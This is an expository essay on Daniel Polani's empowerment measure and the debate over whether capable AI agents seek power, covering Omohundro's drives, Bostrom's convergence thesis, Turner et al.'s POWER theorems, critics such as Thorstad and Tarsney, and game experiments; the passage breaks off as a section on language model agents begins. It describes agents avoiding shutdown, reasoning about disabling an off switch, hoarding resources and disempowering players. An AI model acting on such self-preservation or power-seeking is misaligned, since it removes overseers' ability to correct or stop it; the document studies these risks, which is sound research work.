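# Daniel Polani's empowerment and the debate over power-seeking AI

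## What empowerment measures and why capable agents are expected to seek power

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent's possible actions can affect what that agent will later perceive. An agent here is anything that senses and acts on its surroundings, such as a bacterium, a person or a robot. Researchers in artificial life and robotics have used the measure since 2005 to give machines a goal when they have no task. Writers on the risks of AI expect highly capable agents to seek power almost regardless of their goals. They take power to mean survival, resources and freedom to act, which looks much like empowerment.

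Daniel Polani is a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire in England. In their 2005 paper *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment as a task-independent motive that could guide an agent with no assigned goal.

### A motive without a task

Designers of adaptive systems usually write a new utility function, a rule that scores situations as better or worse, for each machine and job. The Hertfordshire group wanted a single function for all of them. *Empowerment*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv from the same year, starts with three seemingly unrelated quantities that each give their holder more options: the sugar around a bacterium, the social status of a chimpanzee and the money in a person's bank account. More sugar keeps the bacterium alive for longer, so it can reach more places. Status gives the chimpanzee a wider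 choice of mates, and money lets the person do more things. Players of the board game Othello had already used the same idea when they began to judge positions by "mobility", the number of moves open to a player.

Klyubin and colleagues explicitly linked empowerment to power from the start. As a rule of thumb for someone who does not know what to do, they suggest choosing whatever leads to higher status and more power, money and control. Their interest was biological, though. Evolution gives feedback mostly through death, so a small population adapts slowly, and a built-in preference for situations with many options might keep individuals alive in the meantime. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) describe such a preference as a guide for behaviour wherever more specific drives have not yet formed.

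### The definition

Counting an agent's actions will not do as a measure of its options. If a hundred different actions all lead to the same perceived result, the agent controls nothing. So the 2005 papers borrow from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded. They treat the agent's actions as a message, the world as the channel that carries it, and the agent's later sensor reading as what arrives at the other end. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

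$$E = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S) = \max_{p(a)} \sum_{a,s} p(a)\,p(s|a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s|a)}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\,p(s|a')}$$

Here *A* is a sequence of *n* actions, where *n* is called the horizon, and *S* is the sensor reading right after the last action. The term *p(s|a)* is the probability of each reading after each action sequence. It describes the agent's body and surroundings, and the agent cannot simply choose it. The fraction compares the probability of a reading after a given sequence with its average probability over all sequences. Where the two are equal, the logarithm is zero and the reading gives no information about what the agent did. The weighted sum of these logarithms is the mutual information *I*, the average number of bits that the reading reveals about which sequence the agent carried out.

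The remaining term, *p(a)*, is how often the agent would use each sequence. Taking the "max" means choosing the frequencies that make the mutual information as large as possible, so empowerment depends on what the agent could do, regardless of what it actually does. Klyubin and colleagues compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying the empty shell of its body.

In a deterministic world, each action sequence has exactly one result, so knowing the sequence removes all uncertainty about the reading. The mutual information therefore equals the uncertainty about the reading before the sequence is known. For *N* distinguishable readings, that uncertainty is greatest when all are equally likely, which the agent can achieve by choosing one sequence for each reading and using those sequences equally often. Empowerment is then log₂ *N*, the logarithm of the number of distinguishable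 states the agent can reach.

Take a robot on a walled floor of square cells. At each step it can move in one of four directions or stay put, and its sensor reports its position. With a horizon of one step:

| Situation | Cells the robot can reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| In the open | 5 | log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits |
| Beside a wall | 4 | 2 bits |
| In a corner | 3 | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits |
| Switched off | 1 | 0 bits |

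On an unbounded floor, the count grows to 13 cells for two steps and 61 for five, or about 5.93 bits. Because of the logarithm, a much longer horizon adds rather little in a uniform world. An object the agent can move makes a bigger difference. When Klyubin and colleagues put a pushable box on the grid, five-step empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, since the agent could now change the box's position as well as its own. A box it could not push lowered empowerment slightly, to 5.86 bits at worst, by blocking some paths.

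Randomness can reduce empowerment to zero. If the robot's wheels carry it to one of the five cells at random, whichever action it selects, it can still reach all five, but every action has the same spread of results. The fraction in the formula is then always 1, and empowerment is 0 bits. Partial noise gives values in between. A robot with two buttons, left and right, has 1 bit of empowerment if they always work, about 0.53 bits if they do the opposite one time in ten, and 0 bits if they do so half the time.

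An agent's effects on its environment also add to its empowerment only if the agent can perceive them, however much they may matter to others. In the experiment with the pushable box, a robot whose sensor did not register the box had the same empowerment everywhere, 5.93 bits, although it could still push the box around. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) therefore describe empowerment as a measure of both an agent's control over its environment and its ability to sense that control.

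### How an empowerment maximiser acts

The formula assigns a number to a situation. To choose actions with it, an agent needs a model that predicts the state each action leads to. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, describe the usual rule, in which the agent computes the empowerment of each predicted state and takes the action with the highest value. If an action can lead to several states, the agent averages their empowerment.

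In the corner, with a horizon of one step, the robot compares staying (1.58 bits) with moving one cell along either wall (2 bits), and it moves. It then steps away from the wall to a cell that scores 2.32 bits. After that, the neighbouring cells in the open all score the same, so the rule no longer favours any move, although a wall several cells away would still affect the scores of a robot with a five-step horizon. If one of the robot's actions pressed its own off switch, the next state would score 0 bits, and the robot would avoid that action as long as another led to a higher score, even without an added penalty for being off.

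The frequencies *p(a)* that yield the maximum in the formula are used only to score a state, not to make this choice. Salge and Polani illustrate the difference with an agent near a cliff. The agent may prefer to stand where it could jump, because jumping is one more option, but it will not jump if the fall would break it. If its footing is unreliable, it stays a little further from the edge.

An agent can raise its empowerment by moving to better places. Klyubin and colleagues note that it can also change its own sensors and actuators so that it can do more and observe more of the effects of its actions. They studied such changes in the context of evolution, but the definition of empowerment is not limited to that context, and an agent able to rebuild itself would have the same incentive to make them.

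### Omohundro's drives

The argument that capable agents will seek power developed separately from empowerment and starts from agents that do have a goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, published in conference proceedings the following year, the computer scientist Omohundro (2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show "drives", by which he means "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

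Omohundro's standard example is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 presentation, Omohundro (2009) derives the drives from that goal one at a time. The robot has reason to improve itself, because a better algorithm would help in every later game. It has reason to study itself and state its goal precisely before it alters its own code, since a careless change could spoil its whole future. It also has reason to make its preferences consistent. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste its resources, and others can exploit it.

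The next drive is to protect the goal itself, because a book-loving agent that someone turned into a book-burner would work against everything it now values. The same reasoning applies to how the agent measures success. A chess robot built to maximise a counter of games won could simply increment the counter, while one built to win actual games has reason to guard against that. An agent also has reason to protect itself, because a robot that is off plays no chess. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, says his nine-year-old nephew easily understands this point. Finally, an agent has reason to acquire space, time, free energy and matter, which serve almost any goal, and to use them efficiently.

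None of these steps requires malice or a liking for power. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) attributes the danger to what the goal leaves out. A function that rewards only chess gives no negative weight to murder, so if a roboticist keeps trying to unplug the machine, permanently stopping the roboticist becomes a useful subgoal. Omohundro therefore thinks designers can counter the drives by building in cooperative goals and surrounding such systems with laws and enforcement.

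### Bostrom's thesis

The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into a general claim, the instrumental convergence thesis. Some things, he holds, raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, and many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He lists five, and he kept the same five in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

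- **Self-preservation.** An agent whose goal lies in the future can usually do more for it by still being there.
- **Goal-content integrity.** An agent is more likely to serve its present goal later if it still has that goal later. For software that can copy itself or switch bodies, Bostrom considers this more basic than survival.
- **Cognitive enhancement.** Better reasoning and information lead to better decisions.
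- **Technological perfection.** Better technology turns the same inputs into more of what the agent values.
- **Resource acquisition.** Matter and energy can serve nearly any project, including backups and defences.

Even a modest goal may not limit how many resources an agent seeks. An agent that only has to make 32 paperclips could keep using resources to recheck the count, as long as it had no better use for them.

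Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that filing a tax return is a convergent means for people in modern societies, though nobody has a drive to do it. He also says that whether a means is useful depends on the agent's situation. An agent with reliable expert advisers may need little intelligence itself, one that faces equally powerful rivals may lose more than it gains by expanding, and an agent might even rewrite its final goal to convince partners that it will keep its word. John Danaher, in a 2014 commentary for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, found that last case odd. He argued that such an agent would more plausibly pretend to change its goal while keeping the old one, and that if final goals really were so easy to change, arguments that rely on their stability would be somewhat weaker.

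The philosopher Thorstad (2026) raises a more damaging objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Even if certain things would help agents reach their goals, he argues, it doesn't follow that agents will pursue them. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. And an agent may pursue some power without pursuing enough to disempower humanity, in the ordinary sense of ending people's control over their own future. Thorstad is right that the thesis needs a separate argument that agents will pursue what would help them. The inference is strong for Omohundro's chess robot, which values only one thing. It weakens as an agent comes to care about how its power would harm others, so a good deal depends on what future systems will value.

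### Power as a means and as an end

Neither list includes "power", but the word came to stand for what the entries have in common. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized the idea mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defining power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. A state with many reachable futures seems to offer that ability, which is why empowerment invites comparison with power.

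The two literatures, however, give power different roles in an agent's goals. In Bostrom's terms, an agent values something instrumentally if it serves a further goal, and finally if the agent values it for its own sake. The convergence thesis is about instrumental value. The chess robot gathers computers to win games, and would give up half of them or accept being switched off if that won more games. An empowerment maximiser is designed to value finally its capacity to affect its own perceptions, and it gives up options only to gain or protect others. Its behaviour alone therefore cannot confirm the convergence thesis, which is a prediction about agents built to want something else.

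The debate over Polani's measure concerns three questions. The first is whether the states in which an agent has high empowerment are also the states in which it has power in the convergence thesis's sense. The second is whether an agent that maximises its own empowerment is dangerous to the people around it. The third is whether an AI system that maximised the empowerment of humans, rather than its own, would be safe.

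## How Turner et al.'s measure of power differs from empowerment

Whether an agent with high empowerment also has power in the convergence thesis's sense depends on how one measures power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner et al., NeurIPS 2021), the strongest formal case for the thesis, defines POWER as an agent's average ability to achieve goals. It proves that in environments with certain symmetries, most goals make it optimal to seek power.

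### Power as average success

Turner and colleagues model the world as a Markov decision process: a finite set of states, the actions open to the agent in each, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function assigns a number to every state and stands for a goal. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible under that function. Later rewards count for less. The agent multiplies a reward *t* steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, so an agent with γ close to 1 is a patient one. The POWER of a state *s* is then

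$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{r\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_r(s,\gamma) - r(s)\right]$$

Here *V\*ᵣ(s,γ)* is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy for the reward function *r* earns from *s* onwards. Subtracting *r(s)* removes the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent can no longer affect. The expectation 𝔼 averages over reward functions drawn from a distribution 𝒟, which the modeller chooses, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. POWER is therefore the reward per step that an agent could expect from *s* if it received a random goal and then pursued it perfectly.

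In simple cases, POWER and empowerment rank states the same way. Suppose one move decides which of *N* states an agent will stay in permanently, and each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. The agent takes the best of *N* draws, which averages *N*/(*N*+1). With five states, its POWER is 5/6 and its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Both rise with *N*. Noise lowers both, but at different rates. Suppose the two-button robot's buttons lead to two such states. If each button has the other's effect one time in ten, empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.53, while POWER falls only from 0.67 to 0.63. If this happens half the time, POWER is 0.5, the same as for an agent with no choice.

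### Three states measured both ways

The two measures give different results once an agent can keep moving. In the example that runs through the paper, Turner and colleagues let an agent choose between a left room, a right room and a dead end, none of which it can leave. Each room has an entrance and two further states, L1 and L2 in the left room and R1 and R2 in the right. In the left room, the agent can stay in L1 indefinitely, but from L2 it must immediately return to L1. In the right room, it can stay in either R1 or R2 and move freely between them.

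With rewards again uniform between 0 and 1, the dead end has a POWER of 1/2, because the agent collects one random reward forever. From R1 the agent can settle in whichever of two states has the higher reward, so R1's POWER is 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. L1 has a POWER of 7/12 for a very patient agent. Half the time L1 has the higher reward, and the agent stays there and earns 2/3 on average. The other half of the time L2 has the higher reward, but the agent can be there only every other step, so it earns the mean of the two rewards, which averages 1/2.

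| State | What the agent can do from there | POWER as γ approaches 1 | Empowerment at any horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | Stay | 1/2 | 0 bits |
| L1 | Stay, or visit L2 and come straight back | 7/12 ≈ 0.58 | 1 bit |
| R1 | Stay in R1 or R2, or move between them | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 | 1 bit |

Turner and colleagues did not calculate the last column, which follows from the definition of empowerment provided the agent's sensor reports which state it is in. From L1 the agent can end in either L1 or L2 after any number of steps, because it can wait in L1 until the last step and then either stay or move. The sensor can therefore give two distinguishable readings, so the agent's empowerment is 1 bit, the same as in R1.

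Empowerment is equal in two states where POWER differs, because empowerment in its usual form depends only on the sensor reading at the end of the horizon. The agent cannot remain in L2, which doesn't affect empowerment but does matter for any goal that earns reward at every step. If the agent is so impatient that only the next step counts, this restriction no longer affects POWER either, and the POWER of L1 rises to 2/3.

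### The case against empowerment

In an appendix, Turner and colleagues argue that empowerment's horizon is an arbitrary choice that ignores how much the agent cares about the future. Letting the horizon grow without limit doesn't always solve the problem. In one environment they draw, a state's empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it never settles on a value. They also compare two states with equal empowerment at every horizon. POWER is higher for the state that lets the agent choose an intermediate stop and a later destination independently.

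Turner et al. concede that one could adjust empowerment to handle these cases, perhaps by measuring the channel capacity from actions to the whole sequence of states that a fixed policy produces. In the two-room example, this would give 0, 1 and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits over two or more steps, the same ordering as POWER gives. But it would still count alternating between R1 and R2 as a separate option. That option adds nothing to POWER, because no reward function makes alternating strictly better than staying in the better of the two rooms.

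The objection about trajectories is good, and the adjustment largely resolves it. The objection about arbitrary choices is weaker, because POWER depends on the choice of a distribution of goals, which empowerment doesn't need. Turner and colleagues themselves point out that if the only possible goal is to be in the dead end, the dead end has the most POWER. Their model also lets the agent observe the complete state of the world, whereas empowerment accounts for the limits of the agent's sensors.

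### Counting reward functions

Turner and colleagues need a result that doesn't depend on one distribution over reward functions, because they want to say something about goals in general. They get it by counting each reward function's permutations, which are all the ways of reassigning its values among the states. An action is better than another for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour the first action as favour the second. A tie passes this test, so "most" is weaker here than in ordinary speech.

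The two-room example has eight states: the start, the dead end, two entrances and four states inside the rooms. A reward function that gives 1 to a single state and 0 to the rest has eight permutations. Going left and going right are each best under three of them, going to the dead end is best under one, and the last, which rewards only the start, makes no choice better than another. The tie between left and right breaks if the function instead gives 1 to one state and 0.6 to another, and the agent maximises its average reward over an unlimited future. If the 1 is in L2 and the 0.6 in R1, going left earns 0.5 on average and going right earns 0.6. If the rooms are swapped, so that the 1 is in R2 and the 0.6 in L1, going right earns 1. Going right is best in both cases, so it is best under more permutations than going left.

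In every count, at least as many reward functions favor the right room as the left, and the proof relies on such swaps. Anything the agent can do in the left room it can also do in the right room, with R1 in place of L1 and R2 in place of L2. In the paper's terms, the right-hand options contain a copy of the left-hand ones. (Formally, the options are the patterns of discounted visits to each state that the agent's policies can produce.) So whenever a reward function makes the left better, the swapped function makes the right better. No two functions have the same swapped version, so those favoring the left can't outnumber those favoring the right. The right room also has an option with no counterpart on the left, staying in R2, so in some counts more functions favor the right.

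The same pairing works for POWER. For any bounded distribution of goals, at least as many of its permutations give R1 more POWER than L1 as give L1 more POWER than R1. In this example, going right therefore tends to be both POWER-seeking and optimal.

Shutdown avoidance follows similarly for agents that maximise average reward. Only the states where such an agent ends up matter, since a passing reward makes no difference to an average over an unlimited future. Modellers often represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave. If a reward function makes shutdown the best final state, swapping its reward with that of another lasting state makes the other state best. If there are eleven states in which an agent could remain, including shutdown, and their rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, shutdown is best one time in eleven. Turner and colleagues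 apply the result to the video game Pac-Man. If moving left means death and the agent can reach thousands of lasting situations by moving in other directions, most reward functions favour not moving left, even though few of them resemble the game's score.

An empowerment maximiser avoids the same dead end because it is designed to keep its options open. Turner and colleagues reach their conclusion for agents that don't value options for their own sake, which is why their result is evidence for the convergence thesis.

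### What the theorems leave open

Seeking POWER isn't always the best way to pursue a goal. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3, again with uniform rewards. The first action is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. The more powerful state keeps an extra outcome open, but for most goals it is a detour. An agent that maximised POWER itself would go there anyway, and one that maximised empowerment could make the same kind of mistake.

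The theorems also cover only optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. Turner and colleagues accept that real tasks are seldom fully observable and that trained systems are rarely optimal, but they expect the main conclusions to carry over. In another appendix, they note that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, yet nobody would say that a ticket buyer has the power to win. They propose a version of POWER that replaces the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows of. Empowerment also ignores whether the agent knows which actions lead to an outcome. If some sequence of actions opens a combination lock, the formula counts the open door as reachable even for a person who doesn't know the code.

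The largest gap concerns the effects of power-seeking on others. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. For the effect on people, they cite empowerment research in which agents that minimise a human's empowerment behave as adversaries and agents that maximise it behave helpfully. They add that they do not yet formally understand whether, when or why POWER-seeking policies disempower other agents.

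### From reward functions to real agents

In 2022 Turner extended the theorems from optimal agents to a wide range of decision-making procedures, including ones that settle for a good enough result. The central condition became whether changing a parameter of the procedure, such as its reward function, can redirect it towards different outcomes. In May 2023, however, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a 2019 post that explained the original theory. In the note, Turner described the post as "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend.

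Turner objects that the post treats a reward function as the agent's goal. In practice, rewards determine how an algorithm adjusts a neural network during training, and the trained network does not necessarily pursue reward or anything like it. This objection only partly applies to empowerment. A robot that calculates the empowerment of each predicted state and picks the highest has empowerment as its goal by design, but a network trained with empowerment as its reward might pursue something else.

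Thorstad (2024) reaches a similar conclusion in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* by distinguishing between seeking some power and seeking enough to disempower humanity. Keeping options open falls far short of disempowering humanity. An agent that wants to save the whales also does better with more POWER, and it could seek POWER without harming anyone. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering humans might itself close off an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. These points would apply equally to empowerment, since neither measure, applied to one agent, includes any harm to another.

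Thorstad objects to the counting by imagining that the single shutdown state is replaced with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can roam but never leave. Dreamland contains a copy of everything else available to the agent, so the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If agents really would enter, designers have an easy way to keep them harmless. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike and value them alike, then the number of states was never a good guide to what agents want.

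It is hard to answer this while keeping the counting intact. Realistic goals surely concern the world outside Dreamland, but if that is the reply, the argument depends on which goals are realistic. An empowerment maximiser, by contrast, would not care whether Dreamland's rooms had any point. If its sensors could distinguish 1,024 of them and it could move between any two in one step, Dreamland would offer 10 bits of empowerment, and it would enter unless it could get more elsewhere.

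In the 2026 paper, Thorstad adds that permutations have no influence on what an agent does. An agent that values shutdown most will shut down, even if most permutations of its values would lead it to avoid shutdown. The number of such permutations matters only if training could easily have produced one of them. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and denies that a slightly different upbringing would have reversed that preference. Counting is also a poor guide to the results of training in simpler cases. Far more functions fit a set of examples but fail on new ones than fit them and generalise, yet trained networks often generalise.

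The best reply to this objection is to model the training. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, start from the results about most reward functions and examine how the training process affects the incentives. Without an account of training, the theorems show that a designer must steer towards particular goals to avoid power-seeking, but not how hard the steering is. The objection applies in full to anyone who uses empowerment to predict what agents with other goals will do, but not to a machine built to maximise empowerment, because its goal is already known.

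### How far any single measure can predict

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the thesis without Markov decision processes. The agent maximises expected utility in a finite tree of choices and chance events, and nobody knows which final outcomes it values. One position gives more power than another if it makes available every probability distribution over outcomes that the other does, and some more. An agent with random goals is then more likely to choose the more powerful position than the less powerful one. If the larger set of distributions extends beyond the smaller in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the more powerful position, and will accept at least a small risk to reach it.

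Real choices are rarely so simple, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and face equal chances of the other three. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that likes every outcome but one prefers the first position, because it can rule that outcome out and be certain of a good result. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, because its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2 instead of 1/3.

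POWER with uniform rewards ties the two positions at 0.6 each. Empowerment, if the agent can perceive the outcome, is 0.42 bits for ruling out one outcome and 0.21 bits for raising one outcome's probability. Both results are consistent with the agent's abilities. The positions offer different kinds of control, and which kind is worth more depends on what the agent wants, so any single number that ranks or ties them will be wrong for some agents.

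Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. Almost any goal makes such power attractive, unless the alternative is already very good or gaining the power would require a very large sacrifice. The two measures also converge in this case, because an agent that can bring about any outcome at will has the highest possible POWER and, if it can perceive the outcomes, the highest possible empowerment. Tarsney expects the thesis to predict relatively little in a world of many competing agents, where none has a realistic chance of such power.

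Tarsney also leaves open whether one agent's power must come at another's expense. Suppose some friends are ordering a pizza, and all are so deferential that any one of them could get any toppings just by asking. Each then has both absolute power and full empowerment over the order. Once they want different toppings and stop giving way, one person's power to get mushrooms depends on the others' inability to prevent it.

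## Whether an agent that maximises its own empowerment is a model of dangerous power-seeking

An agent that maximises only its own options has no direct reason to harm anyone. It comes into conflict with people when they can take its options away, or when they need the same things it does. Researchers have simulated both situations with agents that maximise empowerment.

### The robot and the off switch

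In *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, Salge and Polani model a robot and a person moving around a floor with obstacles. A safety mechanism turns the robot off whenever the two come within a fixed distance of each other. They calculate the robot's three-step empowerment for every possible position. Empowerment is zero inside the shutdown distance, and it is low just outside because the person might step closer. A robot that seeks positions with higher empowerment therefore stays away from the person, even though its goal doesn't refer to people or to being turned off.

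How far the robot stays from the person depends on how well it can predict the person. With a more accurate model, in which the person was heading for the upper left, the area of low empowerment shifted that way, and the robot could stay close behind the person while losing less empowerment.

This robot avoids shutdown but does not resist it, because it can only move and cannot disable the switch. Nothing in the formula would stop a robot that could. Disabling the switch would remove the zone of zero empowerment, so such a robot would prefer to do it as soon as the benefit fell within its horizon.

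Salge and Polani also mapped how strongly the person's movements could affect the robot's position. This influence was greatest in a ring at the shutdown distance, where the robot's own empowerment began to fall. They conclude that control over any one shared variable is limited, so if one agent has all of it, the other has none.

For example, suppose a person and a robot each have a button that toggles a lamp, and both decide at the same moment whether to press. If the person presses at random half the time, the lamp ends up on half the time whatever the robot does, so the robot has 0 bits of empowerment over it. If the robot jams the person's button, the robot has 1 bit and the person has 0. The robot would also have 1 bit if it could foresee the person's choice, so it has a reason to prefer predictable people as well as powerless ones.

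### A companion that fled the player

In 2016, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton's *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation* tested a related motive in a simple dungeon game. A companion NPC (a non-player character, controlled by the computer) and a player took turns to move, shoot or wait while enemies attacked them. The companion maximised a weighted sum of the player's empowerment (0.5), the companion's influence over what the player perceived (0.3) and its own empowerment (0.2).

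Even so, the companion tended to flee from the player. Its model treated all of the player's possible actions as equally likely, so within shooting range there was always some chance that the player would kill the companion and reduce its empowerment to zero. In a 2017 Quanta Magazine interview, *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World*, Salge said the companion was "very afraid of you" and in effect took the human for "kind of a psychopath".

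The researchers responded by adding a "trust" assumption, which made the companion ignore any action by the player that was likely to cut the companion's empowerment to zero in a single step. It became more willing to stay within range, because its predictions had changed, though its goal had not. That is enough for a friendly player, but the assumption is false for an operator who means to shut a machine down. A machine that predicted people accurately would keep its distance again.

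Salge also told Quanta Magazine that the companion would occasionally shoot the player. A player with ten health points could lose eight or nine without losing any ability to act over the next few steps, so shooting the player had the same value as not shooting. The researchers fixed this by making actions fail more often as health declined, so that a player at half health would fail half the time. Salge thought that having the companion look further ahead would also have made spare health count.

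The companion gained no power by shooting. It caused harm because it was indifferent to something its measure left out, as in Omohundro's example of the chess robot.

### Characters built to disempower the player

Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, reversed the sign on the player's empowerment in a game character's decision rule. The character looked three steps ahead and weighted its own empowerment at 0.5, the player's at −0.5 and its influence over what the player perceived at 0.1. The researchers controlled the player, and varied the level and the character's abilities while keeping the rule the same. They described the resulting behaviour but did not measure how often it occurred.

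| Situation | What the character did |
|---|---|
| It can only move, on a platform surrounded by lava | Closed in on the player and blocked its movement |
| It can also push | Pushed the player into the lava and blocked every way back |
| It can also heal the player | Pushed the player in, then kept it alive but too weak to escape |
| It can fly and shoot, and the player can only strike at close range | Escaped over the lava, then returned to shoot from a distance |
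| Both can push and strike, and one tile restores health | Took the tile when its own health ran low, pushing the player off if necessary |
| It can trigger distant turrets | Shot the player with them on its way to the goal |

Most of this is weak evidence about self-empowerment, because the designers had made the player's loss part of the goal. In a level split in two by a wall, a character maximising only its own empowerment would have stayed in the middle of its half, away from the narrow gaps. The fight over the healing tile may not have been only competition for resources, because pushing the player off also lowered the player's empowerment.

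The healing is more informative because it depended on the character's own empowerment. When the researchers reduced the weight on that empowerment, the character let the player die. A living player was one more thing the character could affect. This partly supports Gallow's argument that disempowering people could reduce an agent's own options, but the character kept the player available to itself while leaving the player almost no options.

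### What Salge and Polani intended

The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Third Law tells a robot to protect its own existence, unless that conflicts with human safety or human orders. Salge and Polani use self-empowerment to stand in for this law only, and combine it with two motives that concern people. They exclude machines designed purely as self-preserving life forms, and they do not claim their measures are sufficient for ethical behaviour.

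They write that self-empowerment alone gives a robot no direct incentive to approach or avoid people. The robot would be drawn to a person who repaired it and would keep away from one who might switch it off. If people made no difference to its options, it would probably drift away from them over time. In the 2016 game, a companion with no other motive would have gone to the middle of the room.

In the 2017 paper, Polani and Salge also call the kill switch a crude safeguard, because stopping a robot in the middle of a vital task could hurt someone. They suggest that a robot that learns about others largely on its own would need well-organised socialisation before anyone could be confident that it was safe. Salge told Quanta Magazine he was "a bit on the fence" about runaway AI, and named jobs, democracy and privacy as more immediate concerns.

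These points establish what the measure was for, but they are much weaker evidence of what a far more capable agent would do with the same goal.

### Cannell's argument

The case that such an agent would be dangerous comes from Cannell's (2022) blog post *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, which treats empowerment as a usable form of the convergent goal. Final goals are often too distant to plan for directly. Evolution selects for offspring, for example, but people live for decades before having any, so the brain needs a nearer goal that serves almost any distant one. Cannell thinks that this nearer goal is empowerment, and that curiosity, the pursuit of status and even fun are evolved approximations to it.

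A capable AI will also need a model of the world that includes itself and other agents. It is selfish if it plans for its own future empowerment and altruistic if it plans for ours. Cannell calls the selfish version the pure form of the dangerous AI that neither loves nor hates people but "simply does not care". The altruistic version would need power too, so at first nobody could tell the two apart by what they said or did.

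The replies mostly attack the altruistic version, but they also undermine the claim that empowerment can stand in for other goals. Charlie Steiner objects that an AI maximising a person's power would oppose that person using it up, and would be willing to turn anyone, whether an ordinary human or a sadist, into someone who wanted only power. JenniferRM asks what it would do with a person who, after 500 good years, chose to die. Another commenter imagines a box that encrypts a person's actions and uses the output to decide the fate of the universe. The person would have enormous influence over what happened, but no way to steer it towards anything they valued.

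Cannell concedes that empowerment does not fit agents that want to die, and that it represents only the long-term part of what others want, hence the "almost" in the title. Otherwise, Cannell maintains that as an agent becomes more patient, the best plan for its real goal and the best plan for empowerment become the same. This claim is much stronger than anything Turner and colleagues proved about most reward functions. Steiner's objection is the most damaging because a patient agent can delay using its power but must eventually use it to achieve anything else.

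### Where the analogy breaks down

In Salge and Polani's cliff example, the agent values the option of jumping without using it, whereas an agent with an important enough goal at the bottom would jump. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser eventually turns its resources into paperclips, but an empowerment maximiser would keep them available for other uses. The empowerment maximiser has less reason to do anything irreversible, but it also has no task whose completion would let it stop acquiring resources. It might therefore leave people without resources they need, much as the paperclip maximiser would.

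A second difference is the planning horizon. The simulated agents looked two or three steps ahead and chose whichever next state had the highest value. Acting on its own empowerment alone, the 2016 companion would not have entered a narrow corridor, because its options shrank there, even if a much larger room lay beyond its horizon. A power-seeker of the kind Bostrom describes accepts such temporary losses for a later gain.

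However, the short horizon is a computational limit, not a safeguard. An agent with five actions must consider 125 three-step sequences, but nearly ten million ten-step ones. Salge and Polani list several approximations that would reduce the computation, and they want better ones. A longer horizon might have stopped the companion from shooting the player, but it would also let an agent see the benefits of disabling a switch or stockpiling supplies.

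The danger depends on what the agent's sensors cover. Salge and Polani point out that an agent that senses only its position will care only about mobility. It would compete with people for floor space, but not for money or electricity unless these affected its movement. An empowerment maximiser might also not need to control much of the world. Cannell notes that a program could score highly by echoing its own commands back to itself, and a robot could do so by standing in front of a mirror. To prevent this, Cannell would measure influence over the state of the world instead of over the sensors. This fixes the measure but brings an empowerment maximiser closer to the agent Bostrom warns about, because the state of the world includes everything people need.

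Self-empowerment is a reasonable model of why an agent with no ill will might avoid shutdown or take control of something it shares with people, but a poor model of what a goal-directed agent would do with power. The agents in these games had neither the foresight nor the abilities to disempower people on a large scale, so it is not reassuring that they didn't.

### Empowerment estimates for language model agents

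Language models that browse websites and use software offer a more realistic test. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) developed a way to estimate such agents' influence from records of what they observed and did, without using their tasks' goals or rewards.

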